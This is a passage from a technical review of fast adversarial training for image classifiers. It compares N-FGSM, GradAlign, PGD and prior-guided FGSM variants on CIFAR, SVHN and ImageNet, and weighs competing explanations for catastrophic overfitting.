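They also trained other methods with a larger budget than the one used for testing. When they trained RS-FGSM at 12/255 and tested it at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 46.08% to 0.00%. GradAlign's robust accuracy rose from 48.14% to 50.60%, but its clean accuracy dropped from 81.90% to 73.29%. N-FGSM's results were similar to GradAlign's, with 50.23% robust and 71.46% clean accuracy. Training with a larger budget than the test budget can thus make a method that doesn't collapse somewhat more robust, but it lowers clean accuracy substantially.

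Noise reduces clean accuracy much less than a gradient step of similar size. In the table, doubling the noise from ε to 2ε at α = ε lowers clean accuracy by 1.0 point, while lengthening the step by a quarter lowers it by more than 4. De Jorge and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained with noise alone or with adversarial steps alone. This is why N-FGSM can exceed the budget so far and still classify clean images about as well as GradAlign. However, noise alone can't replace the gradient step, because it made networks more robust to very small perturbations but gave little protection at larger budgets.

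The shape of the noise hardly matters. Gaussian noise gave 80.44% clean and 48.34% robust accuracy, compared with 80.58% and 48.12% for the default uniform noise with the same standard deviation. Since Gaussian noise has no upper limit, a strict bound on the training perturbation is unnecessary here. These ablations narrow down why noise protects the network but do not settle it.

### Results at larger budgets

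De Jorge and colleagues compared N-FGSM with GradAlign and PGD training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 for 30 epochs on the two CIFAR datasets and 15 on SVHN, with three seeds each. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-50-10.

| Dataset and budget | N-FGSM | GradAlign | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80.58 / 48.12 | 81.90 / 48.14 | 81.41 / 49.58 | 80.71 / 51.33 |
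| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 71.46 / 36.43 | 73.29 / 34.51 | 72.90 / 38.13 | 71.24 / 39.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 63.18 / 27.67 | 61.30 / 26.64 | 64.81 / 9.60 | 62.11 / 32.22 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 54.90 / 26.46 | 56.53 / 25.80 | 55.80 / 27.38 | 54.79 / 28.55 |
| CIFAR-100, 12/255 | 46.06 / 18.95 | 48.87 / 17.86 | 48.20 / 19.83 | 46.05 / 21.20 |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 37.91 / 14.34 | 38.93 / 13.62 | 37.97 / 4.79 | 37.81 / 16.59 |
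| SVHN, 6/255 | 92.25 / 58.42 | 92.53 / 57.34 | 93.77 / 60.53 | 92.46 / 63.90 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 89.56 / 45.63 | 90.10 / 43.85 | 94.63 / 20.68 | 89.67 / 53.95 |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 81.48 / 26.13 | 84.01 / 23.62 | 94.16 / 0.02 | 80.08 / 37.65 |

RS-FGSM scored essentially zero in every one of these settings except CIFAR-10 at 8/255. N-FGSM collapsed in none of them.

The differences in robustness between N-FGSM and GradAlign are small and mostly favour N-FGSM. In several rows where N-FGSM leads, it is less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10 at 12/255, for example, it is 1.9 points more robust but 1.8 points less accurate. The two methods seem to reach similar trade-offs between robustness and accuracy. N-FGSM's clear advantage is that it requires less computation.

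Training with PGD-2 takes three forward-backward passes per update, 50% more computation than N-FGSM's two, and gains 1 to 2 points of robustness at moderate budgets. But it collapses at 14/255 and above on the two CIFAR datasets, and at 8/255 and above on SVHN. In these experiments, N-FGSM's strong noise protected the network at budgets where a second gradient step did not.

PGD-10 is more robust than N-FGSM throughout the table. On CIFAR-10 its lead is negligible at 2/255 (79.47% against 79.43%) but grows to 3.2 points at 8/255 and 4.6 at 16/255. On SVHN it leads by 8.3 points at 8/255 and 11.5 at 12/255. Clean accuracy is similar, so N-FGSM does not trade robustness for clean accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that extra steps matter more as the budget grows because there is a larger region to search.

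AutoAttack results are also worth checking because of the weakness that Schwinn and colleagues found with SPSA, since AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM scored 44.36% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 30.45% at 12/255, compared with 44.11% and 28.66% for GradAlign. At 16/255 the two were nearly equal, at 19.00% and 18.40%. N-FGSM scored 27.67% under PGD-50-10 at 16/255, almost 9 points higher than under AutoAttack, so the PGD figures for the largest budgets are too optimistic. N-FGSM still did not collapse at these budgets, because a collapsed network would score near zero under AutoAttack.

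N-FGSM also worked in a few less standard settings. With VGG-16, an older network without a ResNet's shortcut connections, FGSM reached 44.00% robust accuracy at 8/255 but collapsed at 10/255. N-FGSM scored 38.25% at 10/255 and 25.72% at 16/255. On PreAct ResNet-18, it still avoided collapse at 24/255, with 15.30% robust and 40.16% clean accuracy, although a network that weak has little practical use. De Jorge and colleagues also found that N-FGSM prevented collapse when they limited the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

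On the long schedules where RS-FGSM tends to collapse, N-FGSM showed only robust overfitting, with robust accuracy falling from 48.48% at the best checkpoint to 36.56% at the end. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the whole run to check that the network had not collapsed and then recovered. GradAlign collapsed at its usual penalty weight. When they roughly tripled that weight, its accuracy fell about as much as N-FGSM's, from 47.86% to 36.17%. Even the best checkpoint from the long N-FGSM run was only 0.4 points better than the final model from the 30-epoch schedule, so there was little reason to train for longer.

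### ImageNet

There is less evidence from ImageNet, where De Jorge and colleagues compared only the three methods that need two passes per update. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-50-10.

| Training method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.72 / 38.21 | 48.50 / 25.86 | 48.55 / 0.08 |
| RS-FGSM | 56.29 / 36.86 | 50.81 / 25.12 | 47.67 / 16.49 |
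| N-FGSM | 54.39 / 38.07 | 47.56 / 26.28 | 47.70 / 17.12 |

At 2/255, FGSM is slightly better than N-FGSM on both clean accuracy and robustness. At 4/255, N-FGSM gains 0.4 points of robustness over FGSM and loses 0.9 points of clean accuracy. The difference between the two is large only at 6/255, where FGSM collapses. N-FGSM leads RS-FGSM by 0.63 points at 6/255, but there is no spread across seeds to compare that lead with.

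The settings also differed from the defaults. The noise was apparently only as wide as the budget (the reported k is 1, while the default is 2), and at 6/255 the step was 4/255 rather than the full budget. These runs therefore don't test the strong noise that distinguishes N-FGSM on the smaller datasets. The shorter step could by itself explain part of the stability at 6/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 4/255 did not collapse either, so testing that network at 6/255 would be a useful control.

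N-FGSM also had its own learning-rate schedule. While debugging, de Jorge and colleagues accidentally made the rate drop to 0.04 right after the first epoch instead of gradually. They kept the change because it improved N-FGSM's clean and robust accuracy at 4/255 and 6/255. It did not help FGSM or RS-FGSM at those settings. Choosing the better schedule for each method is reasonable, but N-FGSM's 0.63-point lead is small enough that further tuning of RS-FGSM could reverse it.

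### Where the default settings were not enough

The default settings of k = 2ε and α = ε worked in most of the experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. De Jorge and colleagues had to change them in these cases:

- On SVHN at ε = 12/255, PreAct ResNet-18 needed stronger noise, with k = 3ε.
- On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, the larger network WideResNet-28-10 needed k = 4ε. It reached 25.01% robust accuracy, slightly below GradAlign's 26.26%.
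- On SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255, WideResNet-28-10 needed a smaller step of 8/255, which worked better than more noise. Its robust accuracy was 30.47% and 22.43%.

All of these are large budgets for their datasets, and most of them come from the larger network. This fits de Jorge and colleagues' observation that collapse seemed harder to prevent in the wide network. A noise level of 2ε is a good starting value, but it does not guarantee that training will avoid collapse, so N-FGSM still needs to be checked with PGD on a new dataset or network. Experiments from 2026 found failures on medical images.

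GradAlign needed more adjustment in the same comparison. Its penalty weight changes with the budget, and the values that worked for PreAct ResNet-18 led to collapse on CIFAR-100 with the wide network. On SVHN at budgets of 6/255 and above, de Jorge and colleagues found no setting that made it competitive on the wide network, and some runs produced a network that gave nearly the same answer for every image. They acknowledge that more tuning might have helped. They published the configuration for every dataset, network and budget along with their code to make N-FGSM's exceptions easier to reproduce.

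### Combining N-FGSM with a regularizer

Because N-FGSM changes only the perturbation, it can be combined with methods that change the loss. De Jorge and colleagues combined it with guided adversarial training (GAT), which adds a penalty when the network's outputs on clean and attacked images differ. GAT normally builds its perturbations with a variant of RS-FGSM that starts from random two-valued noise. Replacing that attack with N-FGSM gave the following results on CIFAR-10 with PreAct ResNet-18, with clean accuracy again listed before accuracy under PGD-50-10.

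| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 10/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 80.58 / 48.12 | 75.98 / 41.56 | 71.46 / 36.43 | 63.18 / 27.67 |
| GAT | 76.75 / 50.98 | 73.71 / 43.34 | 80.44 / 14.93 | 82.17 / 1.25 |
| N-FGSM with GAT penalty | 78.28 / 51.80 | 75.66 / 44.97 | 73.56 / 38.71 | 65.48 / 27.87 |

GAT on its own is more robust than N-FGSM up to 10/255 and then collapses. With N-FGSM's perturbations, it stays stable and gains both clean and robust accuracy at 8/255 and 10/255. At those two budgets, the combination also closes the robustness gap to PGD-10, which scored 51.33% and 45.02%, although the combination's clean accuracy at 8/255 is 2.4 points lower. At 12/255, adding the GAT penalty to N-FGSM improves clean and robust accuracy by more than 2 points each. At 16/255, the penalty hardly changes robustness. NuAT, a related penalty, raises robustness to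 29.19% at that budget, but clean accuracy falls by more than 10 points, to 52.79%.

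## Why does stronger noise prevent the collapse?

N-FGSM's results show that strong noise stabilizes single-step training, but not how. The earliest explanation was that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Later explanations are that noise smooths the loss, or that it varies the perturbation too much for the network to specialize in resisting one version of it. There is strong evidence against length as a general explanation. The evidence slightly favours smoothing over variety but doesn't settle the question.

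### Does noise make the perturbation shorter?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued in 2020 that the random start of RS-FGSM helps because noise followed by clipping shortens the perturbation on average, not because the random start is important in itself. The loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance, so a single step remains a good attack.

We compare the length between methods using the average squared change per pixel. We consider a pixel with a positive gradient entry (the negative case is symmetric) and assume that the sign of the gradient does not depend on the noise.

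- FGSM moves the pixel by exactly ε, so the squared change is ε².
- RS-FGSM with α = ε starts anywhere between −ε and ε, and its step ends anywhere between 0 and 2ε. Half of these end points lie beyond ε, and clipping moves them to ε, which gives a squared change of ε². The other half lie between 0 and ε, with an average square of ε²/3. The overall average is 2ε²/3, or about 0.67ε².
- For N-FGSM, the average is k²/3 + α², as given earlier, which comes to 7ε²/3, or about 2.33ε².

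De Jorge and colleagues make the same comparison with RS-FGSM's recommended step of 1.25ε, which gives 0.79ε². In terms of length rather than squared length, RS-FGSM's perturbation is about 11% shorter than FGSM's, while N-FGSM's is about 53% longer. If noise helped by shortening the perturbation, N-FGSM should collapse sooner than FGSM.

The proof also assumes that the noise and the gradient sign are independent, which is exactly true only for a linear loss. The conclusion depends little on this assumption. N-FGSM's squared length would fall to ε² only if the gradient step opposed the noise at about five out of six pixels, and on a nearly linear loss it should do so at about half. Simulated lengths were also close to those given by the formula.

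The ablations by de Jorge and colleagues allow a more direct test. The table sorts their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 by average squared length, calculated with the formulas above. Only RS-FGSM clips the perturbation.

| Noise and step | Squared length per pixel | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM, k = ε, α = 1.25ε | 0.79ε² | 46.08% |
| FGSM, no noise, α = ε | 1.00ε² | 0.00% |
| k = 0.5ε, α = ε | 1.08ε² | 47.93% |
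| k = ε, α = ε | 1.33ε² | 48.16% |
| k = 0.5ε, α = 1.25ε | 1.65ε² | 0.00% |
| k = ε, α = 1.25ε | 1.90ε² | 49.68% |
| k = 2ε, α = ε | 2.33ε² | 48.12% |
| k = ε, α = 1.5ε | 2.58ε² | 0.00% |
| k = 2ε, α = 1.25ε | 2.90ε² | 49.77% |

No cut-off on perturbation length separates the runs that collapsed from those that did not. Adding weak noise to FGSM slightly lengthens the perturbation and prevents the collapse. The run with the longest perturbation in the table is also stable.

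The norm account is partly right. With the noise held fixed, a longer gradient step eventually causes collapse, and FGSM without noise is stable at a budget of 6/255. So the length of the gradient step matters, but total length combines it with the noise, which has the opposite effect. At a step of 2ε, RS-FGSM collapses as FGSM does, but this result doesn't separate the two effects, because its squared length has risen to exactly ε² and clipping has also removed all the noise.

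### Does noise smooth the loss?

Training on randomly shifted copies of an image penalizes functions that change steeply around it. De Jorge and colleagues connect N-FGSM to this idea, which Christopher Bishop worked out mathematically in 1995. For a network with a single output f and the squared-error loss ½(f(x) − y)², small noise with variance σ² per pixel gives

average loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + (σ²/2) · ‖∇f(x)‖².

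This omits a second-derivative term that averages out when the network fits the data well. Uniform noise between −k and k has variance k²/3, so the penalty is 16 times as large at k = 2ε as at k = 0.5ε. That could explain why a longer gradient step needs stronger noise.

Since the penalty depends only on the variance of the noise, Gaussian and uniform noise of equal variance should work equally well. De Jorge and colleagues tested both at three noise levels and three step sizes. Robust accuracy differed by at most 0.22 points across the nine pairs, and training collapsed at the same setting with both kinds of noise, k = 0.5ε with α = 1.25ε. This fits the smoothing account well, though it could also fit an account based on variety.

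The formula is less convincing as a description of the collapse itself. It holds for small noise, but N-FGSM's noise shifts pixels by up to 16/255, and the loss of a collapsed network can curve within 2/255. The penalty is also weak compared with the attack. On a linear loss, N-FGSM's gradient step raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, this increase is about 38 times the typical change from the noise if the gradient entries are roughly normally distributed.

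Noise may have a large effect despite this because the attack stops penalizing steepness once the network has learned to defeat it. Random noise does not rely on the gradient pointing in a useful direction, so its penalty remains. This conjecture would explain why noise prevents collapse but barely changes robust accuracy in runs that are already stable.

De Jorge and colleagues support the smoothing explanation with two direct observations. First, they plotted the loss around a test image over a square spanned by the FGSM perturbation and a random direction. At the end of training, the surfaces were strongly distorted for FGSM and RS-FGSM, which had both collapsed, and nearly flat for N-FGSM and GradAlign. Second, they measured the length of the loss gradient across the test set. It grew by several orders of magnitude when FGSM and RS-FGSM collapsed, but stayed low under N-FGSM and PGD-10.

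Both observations are correlations. The surface plots compare networks that had collapsed with networks that had not, and a distorted surface is part of the collapse. GradAlign and PGD-10 kept the loss smooth without N-FGSM's wide noise, so a smooth loss at the end of training is not evidence of what kept it smooth. De Jorge and colleagues argue that noise stops misleading peaks from forming near the image, whereas earlier work proposed a random step as a way to escape existing peaks. The plots are consistent with De Jorge and colleagues' argument but do not show that noise prevents the peaks.

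The timing supports this explanation somewhat better. In the plain FGSM run of Teymourian and colleagues, gradient alignment, which reflects curvature in random directions, began to fall about 50 batches before robustness was visibly lost, so the loss already had curvature that noise could penalize. Before the collapse, the loss curved more along the attack direction than in random directions. This difference disappeared during the collapse, which suggests that the curvature had spread to almost all directions.

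### Does noise stop the network from fitting one perturbation?

Teymourian and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which they call epsilon overfitting. A network trained with one fixed, fairly large step can learn to resist steps of that length but still fail against steps of other lengths. Training lowers the loss only in the narrow regions that the training attack reaches.

To demonstrate this, they took a collapsed model trained at 8/255 and plotted its accuracy against FGSM steps of many lengths, including negative ones, which move the image against the gradient and should make it easier to classify. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255, whereas with a linear loss it would fall steadily from the longest negative step to the longest positive one. The results for positive steps agree with Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's finding that a step about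 a fifth as long as the full one fooled a collapsed network more often than the full step did, but the results for negative steps are new and show that the distortion extends beyond the line between the clean image and the training example.

The plot describes a network after its collapse, so it cannot show that the fixed step caused the damage. Teymourian and colleagues report that the decision boundary starts to wrap around the clean and attacked images a few updates before the collapse, while the network still classifies the region between them correctly. This makes it more plausible that fitting one step length is part of how the collapse begins.

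They argue that noise prevents epsilon overfitting by making the perturbations more diverse. Multiplying the noise magnitude by k multiplies the volume of possible starting points by k^d, where d is the number of pixel values, and N-FGSM preserves that diversity by not clipping. But volume is a poor measure of protection. On CIFAR-10, doubling the noise from 0.5ε to ε multiplies the volume by about 10^925, yet it raises the largest workable step in the table above only from ε to 1.25ε.

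N-FGSM also hardly varies the distance moved along the attack direction, which is the quantity that matters in their plot. The gradient step always contributes ε. The noise contributes its average over 3,072 pixel values, which is close to zero because positive and negative values nearly cancel. If noise and gradient sign are independent, the distance at ε = 8/255 averages 8 levels per pixel, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. A distance of 2 levels (2/255), at which the collapsed network failed, would practically never occur. The total length of the perturbation also varies by only about 1%.

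N-FGSM does vary the part of the perturbation at right angles to the attack. To defeat the attack, a network must then lower its loss at many scattered end points instead of one. Teymourian and colleagues' definition mentions variety of direction as well as length, so this version of their account remains possible. It is also close to smoothing, because low loss over a wide spread of points requires a function without narrow dips.

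De Jorge and colleagues measured the effective rank of each image's perturbations across several epochs, which is the number of independent patterns that account for 90% of their variance. In epochs 2 to 8, before any method had collapsed, N-FGSM had the highest effective rank, followed by PGD-10, then RS-FGSM, which was slightly above FGSM. This matches the variety account, although N-FGSM's lead probably comes directly from the added noise.

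After FGSM and RS-FGSM collapsed, their counts rose well above those of N-FGSM and PGD-10, and their average perturbations became hard to interpret. Varied perturbations are therefore not enough to indicate stable training, because they can also occur when the gradient's direction changes every epoch. Like the loss surfaces, these measurements are associated with stability but do not establish its cause.

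De Jorge and colleagues also tried varying the length directly. They multiplied each RS-FGSM perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1, which avoided collapse at every budget they tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Both the variety and norm accounts predict this result, because the random factors also cut the average squared length to a third, about 0.26ε². A fixed factor of 0.58 would be a useful control, because it would shorten the perturbation equally without varying it.

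Teymourian and colleagues' own training method, SORA, provides mixed evidence. Removing its random sampling of step lengths lowered PGD-10 accuracy only from 45.56% to 45.35%, but the experiment kept SORA's random start, so it did not remove all variety.

### What the weights do during a collapse

At each checkpoint of the FGSM run described earlier, Pan also saved an exponential moving average of the weights, which gives recent weights more influence. The model with these averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse.

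Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at every step. For 12 such pairs, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path. For the six pairs saved after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, so training does almost nothing to bring them back.

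The path may be less flat than these percentages suggest. Pan's training setup uses label smoothing of 0.4, which replaces the correct label with a mixture of all ten classes. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, even a perfect fit has a loss of about 1.45, while guessing all classes equally gives 2.30. A band of ±7.5% then covers roughly a third of the range between those two values. The contrast with PGD accuracy is still large, but the training loss may have more influence than "nearly blind" implies.

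Pan concludes that fixes to the perturbation can help without explaining the failure, which then keeps returning in new forms. N-FGSM fits this view, since it still collapses when the gradient step is too long for the noise. But the flatness depends on the FGSM loss as well as the weights. PGD accuracy falls steeply along the same path, so a loss based on PGD examples would very likely rise there and push the weights back. Changing the perturbation therefore changes which drifts in the weights raise the training loss.

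Strong noise may work this way. If a collapsed network resists only a narrow set of perturbations, noisy perturbations should fall outside that set and raise the loss. Pan measured the drift only for plain FGSM, not with stronger noise. Computing N-FGSM's loss along the saved path would test this directly. A steep rise would show that noise opposes the drift, but it would not distinguish smoothing from variety, because both predict it.

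Pan's attempted repairs also suggest that the drift is not purely random. Resetting the weights to their average works only if the average stays robust. With plain FGSM, the resets gave 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a continuous pull towards the average gave 0.00%. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which eventually moves the average too. If so, something in plain FGSM training pushes the weights in a consistent direction, and its fixed, noiseless attack is an obvious candidate.

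A random start alone did not prevent catastrophic overfitting in Pan's other experiments. The method designed for these resets starts from random offsets of half the perturbation budget, clips the result and adds penalties to the loss. Without the resets, training still collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10.

Studies also disagree about where in the network the damage occurs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the early layers distort first and most. They form "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that defeat single-step attacks without making the network truly robust, and removing these shortcuts partly restored robustness. Pan found that eight convolution layers in the last two of the network's four stages accounted for 58% of the squared weight change. But those stages contain more than 90% of a ResNet-18's weights,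 so this does not show that individual late weights moved further than early ones.

Pan's PGD-10 accuracy fell from 40.9% to 4.3% in the collapse. Restoring the tensors that changed most, which together accounted for at least 20% of the total change, raised accuracy only to 13.3%.

The damage therefore seems to be spread over many layers. If early-layer shortcuts do contribute to the collapse, noise could plausibly interfere with them, because it reaches those layers first. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's one-layer network, the filter responsible for the collapse amplified pixel noise, and with random noise in the training images, such a filter would increase the training loss.

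### What none of the accounts explains

No explanation predicts how much noise is enough. The smoothing penalty grows with the square of the noise magnitude, but nobody has derived from it why k = 0.5ε is enough for a step of ε but not for a step of 1.25ε. WideResNet-28-10 needed k = 4ε on CIFAR-10 at the largest budget, while on SVHN the same network did better with a shorter step than with more noise. If noise worked only by smoothing or by adding variety, more noise should have worked better than a shorter step in both cases.

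N-FGSM's noise failed to prevent the collapse on PathMNIST, a dataset of medical images. Teymourian and colleagues report that, with its default settings at ε = 8/255, N-FGSM reached 74.86% clean accuracy but only 1.90% under AutoAttack. The noise was as strong and as varied as on CIFAR-10. They point to the dataset's finer textures and smaller differences between classes, which may make the loss surface curve more easily, but these properties don't explain why the noise stopped working.

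A more decisive experiment would start from a single FGSM checkpoint saved a few hundred batches before a collapse. Separate runs could continue from it with no noise, with noise of different strengths, and with gradient steps that vary in length but have the same mean squared length. If noise works by smoothing, curvature in random directions should fall soon after the noise begins, while PGD accuracy is still intact. If varying the step length alone prevents the collapse without changing that curvature, the result would support the variety account, which currently lacks such evidence.

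## Can earlier perturbations give a better starting point than random noise?

N-FGSM uses stronger random noise, while other methods replace the noise with a perturbation computed earlier in training. Wong and colleagues tried this in 2020 because "free" adversarial training, which they wanted to improve on, carries its perturbation over from one weight update to the next. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, FGSM training that started from the previous minibatch's perturbation reached 42.37% accuracy under PGD-50-10, close to the 44.01% from random noise. They saw little reason to expect perturbations computed for other images to be a good starting point, so they concluded that the start only has to be non-zero.

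Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* that starting from earlier perturbations prevented catastrophic overfitting in longer runs of 110 epochs, while starting from random noise did not. Their best version was about as robust as PGD training, but a term they added to the loss contributed more to that result than the starting point did.

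### Three ways to reuse a perturbation

Jia and colleagues first tracked the attack success rate, the share of perturbed images that fool the network during training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this rate dropped sharply at epoch 20 for plain FGSM and at epoch 74 for RS-FGSM, and robust accuracy dropped with it. With PGD-2, some perturbed images still fooled the network after 110 epochs. PGD-2 amounts to FGSM with an adversarial starting point, because its second step begins where the first ended. Jia and colleagues therefore looked for a way to get a similar starting point without computing an extra gradient.

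The success rates show the collapse but not its cause. PGD-2 also collapsed at larger perturbation budgets in experiments by de Jorge and colleagues.

The simplest version, FGSM-BP, starts from the perturbations of the previous batch:

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇L(x + δₜ)) ).

Here t is the batch number. The image x changes from one batch to the next, so δₜ was computed for an unrelated image. FGSM-EP uses the same formula, but t is the epoch number. It stores a perturbation for every training image and starts each image from the perturbation it stored in the previous epoch.

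FGSM-MEP stores two things for each image, a starting point η and a running sum g of its past gradient signs:

s = sign(∇L(x + ηₜ))
δₜ₊₁ = clip( ηₜ + α · s )
gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + s
ηₜ₊₁ = clip( ηₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) ).

The network trains on δₜ₊₁, and the next epoch starts from ηₜ₊₁. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade.

With the published value of μ = 0.3, however, the running sum makes no difference. Each new entry of s is +1 or −1 (unless the gradient is exactly zero), while the old entries together contribute at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, or about 0.43. The sum therefore has the same sign as the newest entry, so ηₜ₊₁ equals δₜ₊₁ and FGSM-MEP reduces to FGSM-EP. Past gradients could outweigh the new one only if μ were above 0.5. Jia and colleagues nevertheless measured slightly better results for FGSM-MEP, so the difference must come from chance or from implementation details that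 the formulas leave out.

### Why might an old perturbation be a stronger start?

An image's perturbation from the previous epoch was computed to raise the loss of a slightly older version of the network. Perturbations that fool one network often fool similar ones, and Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* that this transferability inspired them. FGSM-EP, which starts from the previous perturbation, is therefore close to a two-step attack whose first step was computed an epoch earlier. Random noise has no preferred direction, so on average it would not change a linear loss.

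Reusing perturbations also filters out some unreliable gradients. Suppose α = ε = 8, in units of 1/255, and a pixel's stored perturbation is +8. If its gradient is still positive, clipping keeps the perturbation at +8. If the gradient has turned negative, the perturbation moves to 0, and it reaches −8 only if the gradient is negative again in the next epoch. A pixel therefore gets the full perturbation if its gradient sign is stable, but spends about a third of the epochs at 0 if the sign changes at random.

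Where the attack measures the gradient could also matter. In a collapsed network, the full FGSM step overshoots the harmful region. A gradient measured at the end of the old perturbation may point back towards that region, so the next attack would move inwards and expose the network to it. This is a conjecture, and it applies to FGSM-EP but not to FGSM-BP, whose starting points come from other images.

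Jia and colleagues instead offer a proof that the expected length of their perturbation is at most ε/√d, where d is the number of pixel values, compared with a bound of ε√(d/3) for RS-FGSM. They argue that a shorter perturbation indicates faster convergence. But they assume that the whole gradient step has length at most ε, whereas an unclipped step of size ε at every pixel value has length ε√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, their bound is about ε/55. Changing a single pixel value by ε already exceeds this, so the bound cannot describe the perturbations used in training.

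### How much of the gain comes from the starting point?

The full method also adds a regularizer to the loss:

L(x + δ) + λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + δ₀)‖²,

where δ₀ is the starting point, δ the finished perturbation, f the network's output and λ = 10. The penalty is large when the gradient step changes the output a lot, so it encourages a smooth function between the two points. It resembles the GAT penalty, with the starting point in place of the clean image.

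Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with and without this regularizer. Each cell gives the per cent accuracy on clean images, under 50-step PGD and under AutoAttack, in that order. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD.

| Starting point | No regularizer, best | No regularizer, final | With regularizer, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (RS-FGSM) | 73.81 / 41.26 / 37.07 | 83.82 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 84.41 / 50.63 / 46.80 |
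| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 86.51 / 45.77 / 43.30 | 86.57 / 44.39 / 42.08 | 83.15 / 53.20 / 47.47 |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 85.97 / 45.97 / 43.39 | 86.30 / 44.97 / 42.84 | 82.75 / 53.27 / 47.94 |
| Momentum (FGSM-MEP) | 86.33 / 46.71 / 43.99 | 86.61 / 45.69 / 43.26 | 81.72 / 54.17 / 49.00 |

All three reused starting points prevent the collapse without the regularizer, and training takes 51 minutes, the same as with random noise. But the regularizer also prevents the collapse when training starts from random noise, and this combination is 3.9 points more robust under PGD than FGSM-MEP without the regularizer.

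In FGSM-MEP, the regularizer improves robustness more than the starting point does. Adding the regularizer raises accuracy by 7.5 points under PGD and 5.0 under AutoAttack, but lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points. With the regularizer in place, replacing random noise with the FGSM-MEP start adds another 3.5 points under PGD and 2.2 under AutoAttack, and lowers clean accuracy by another 2.7 points.

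The regularizer also adds computation, because the network has to process the starting image as well as the finished one when it updates its weights. This takes about three forward-backward passes instead of two, and training time rose from 51 to 73 minutes. The claim that the method adds no computation is therefore true only for the starting point.

Without the regularizer, FGSM-EP beats FGSM-BP by only 0.2 points under PGD and 0.1 under AutoAttack, so an image's own old perturbation seems hardly better as a starting point than one from an unrelated image. This fits Wong and colleagues' view that the start only has to be non-zero better than it fits the transferability argument. But RS-FGSM also starts from a non-zero point and still collapsed, so old perturbations must have some property that uniform noise inside the budget lacks.

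### Main results and the 2023 extension

The extension, FGSM-PGK, adds two changes that respond to the quality of the training attack. It first weights each new gradient in the running sum by

Γ = 1 − (accuracy on attacked images) / (accuracy on clean images).

If the network correctly classifies 82% of clean images and 45% of attacked ones, Γ is 0.45. When training collapses, the two accuracies are almost equal, so Γ falls to nearly zero and the older, effective gradients can outweigh the new one. With this weighting, the history can affect the starting point even at μ = 0.3.

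FGSM-PGK also keeps a moving average of the network's weights and gives new weights less influence when the training attack is failing. RS-FGSM with an ordinary moving average still ended at zero robust accuracy. Training with the adaptive average ended at 50.76% under 50-step PGD. The printed rule multiplies a decay rate of 0.999 by a ratio that exceeds 1 during a collapse. The product can exceed 1, which gives the newest weights a negative share of the average, so a working version presumably needs to cap the product.

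The table compares both methods with ten-step PGD training and GradAlign at ε = 8/255. Jia and colleagues trained every network for 110 epochs and reported the best checkpoint. The cells again list clean accuracy, accuracy under 50-step PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PGK | PGD training | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.72 / 54.17 / 49.00 | 81.58 / 55.31 / 49.51 | 82.32 / 52.60 / 48.68 | 83.96 / 46.89 / 43.45 |
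| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.09 / 56.40 / 50.11 | 83.32 / 59.79 / 53.28 | 85.17 / 54.87 / 51.67 | 82.10 / 46.90 / 45.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 58.78 / 31.14 / 25.67 | 56.27 / 32.83 / 26.86 | 57.52 / 28.87 / 25.48 | 54.35 / 22.20 / 18.88 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct ResNet-18 | 43.32 / 23.38 / 17.56 | 43.57 / 25.26 / 18.33 | 43.60 / 19.86 / 16.00 | 43.44 / 18.36 / 14.28 |

FGSM-MEP compares less well with PGD training under AutoAttack than under a PGD attack. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its lead shrinks from 1.6 points under PGD to 0.3 under AutoAttack, and on the wide network it goes from 1.5 points ahead to 1.6 behind. The result is still good for the training time, since the ResNet-18 run took 73 minutes and PGD training took 265.

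FGSM-PGK has higher accuracy than PGD training under AutoAttack in every row, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Part of that lead probably comes from weight averaging, which the PGD models did not use. In the 2023 ablation on CIFAR-10, the new starting point alone gave 44.92% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding weight averaging raised this to 46.08%, while adding the regularizer instead raised it to 49.02%. Combining all three gave 49.51%.

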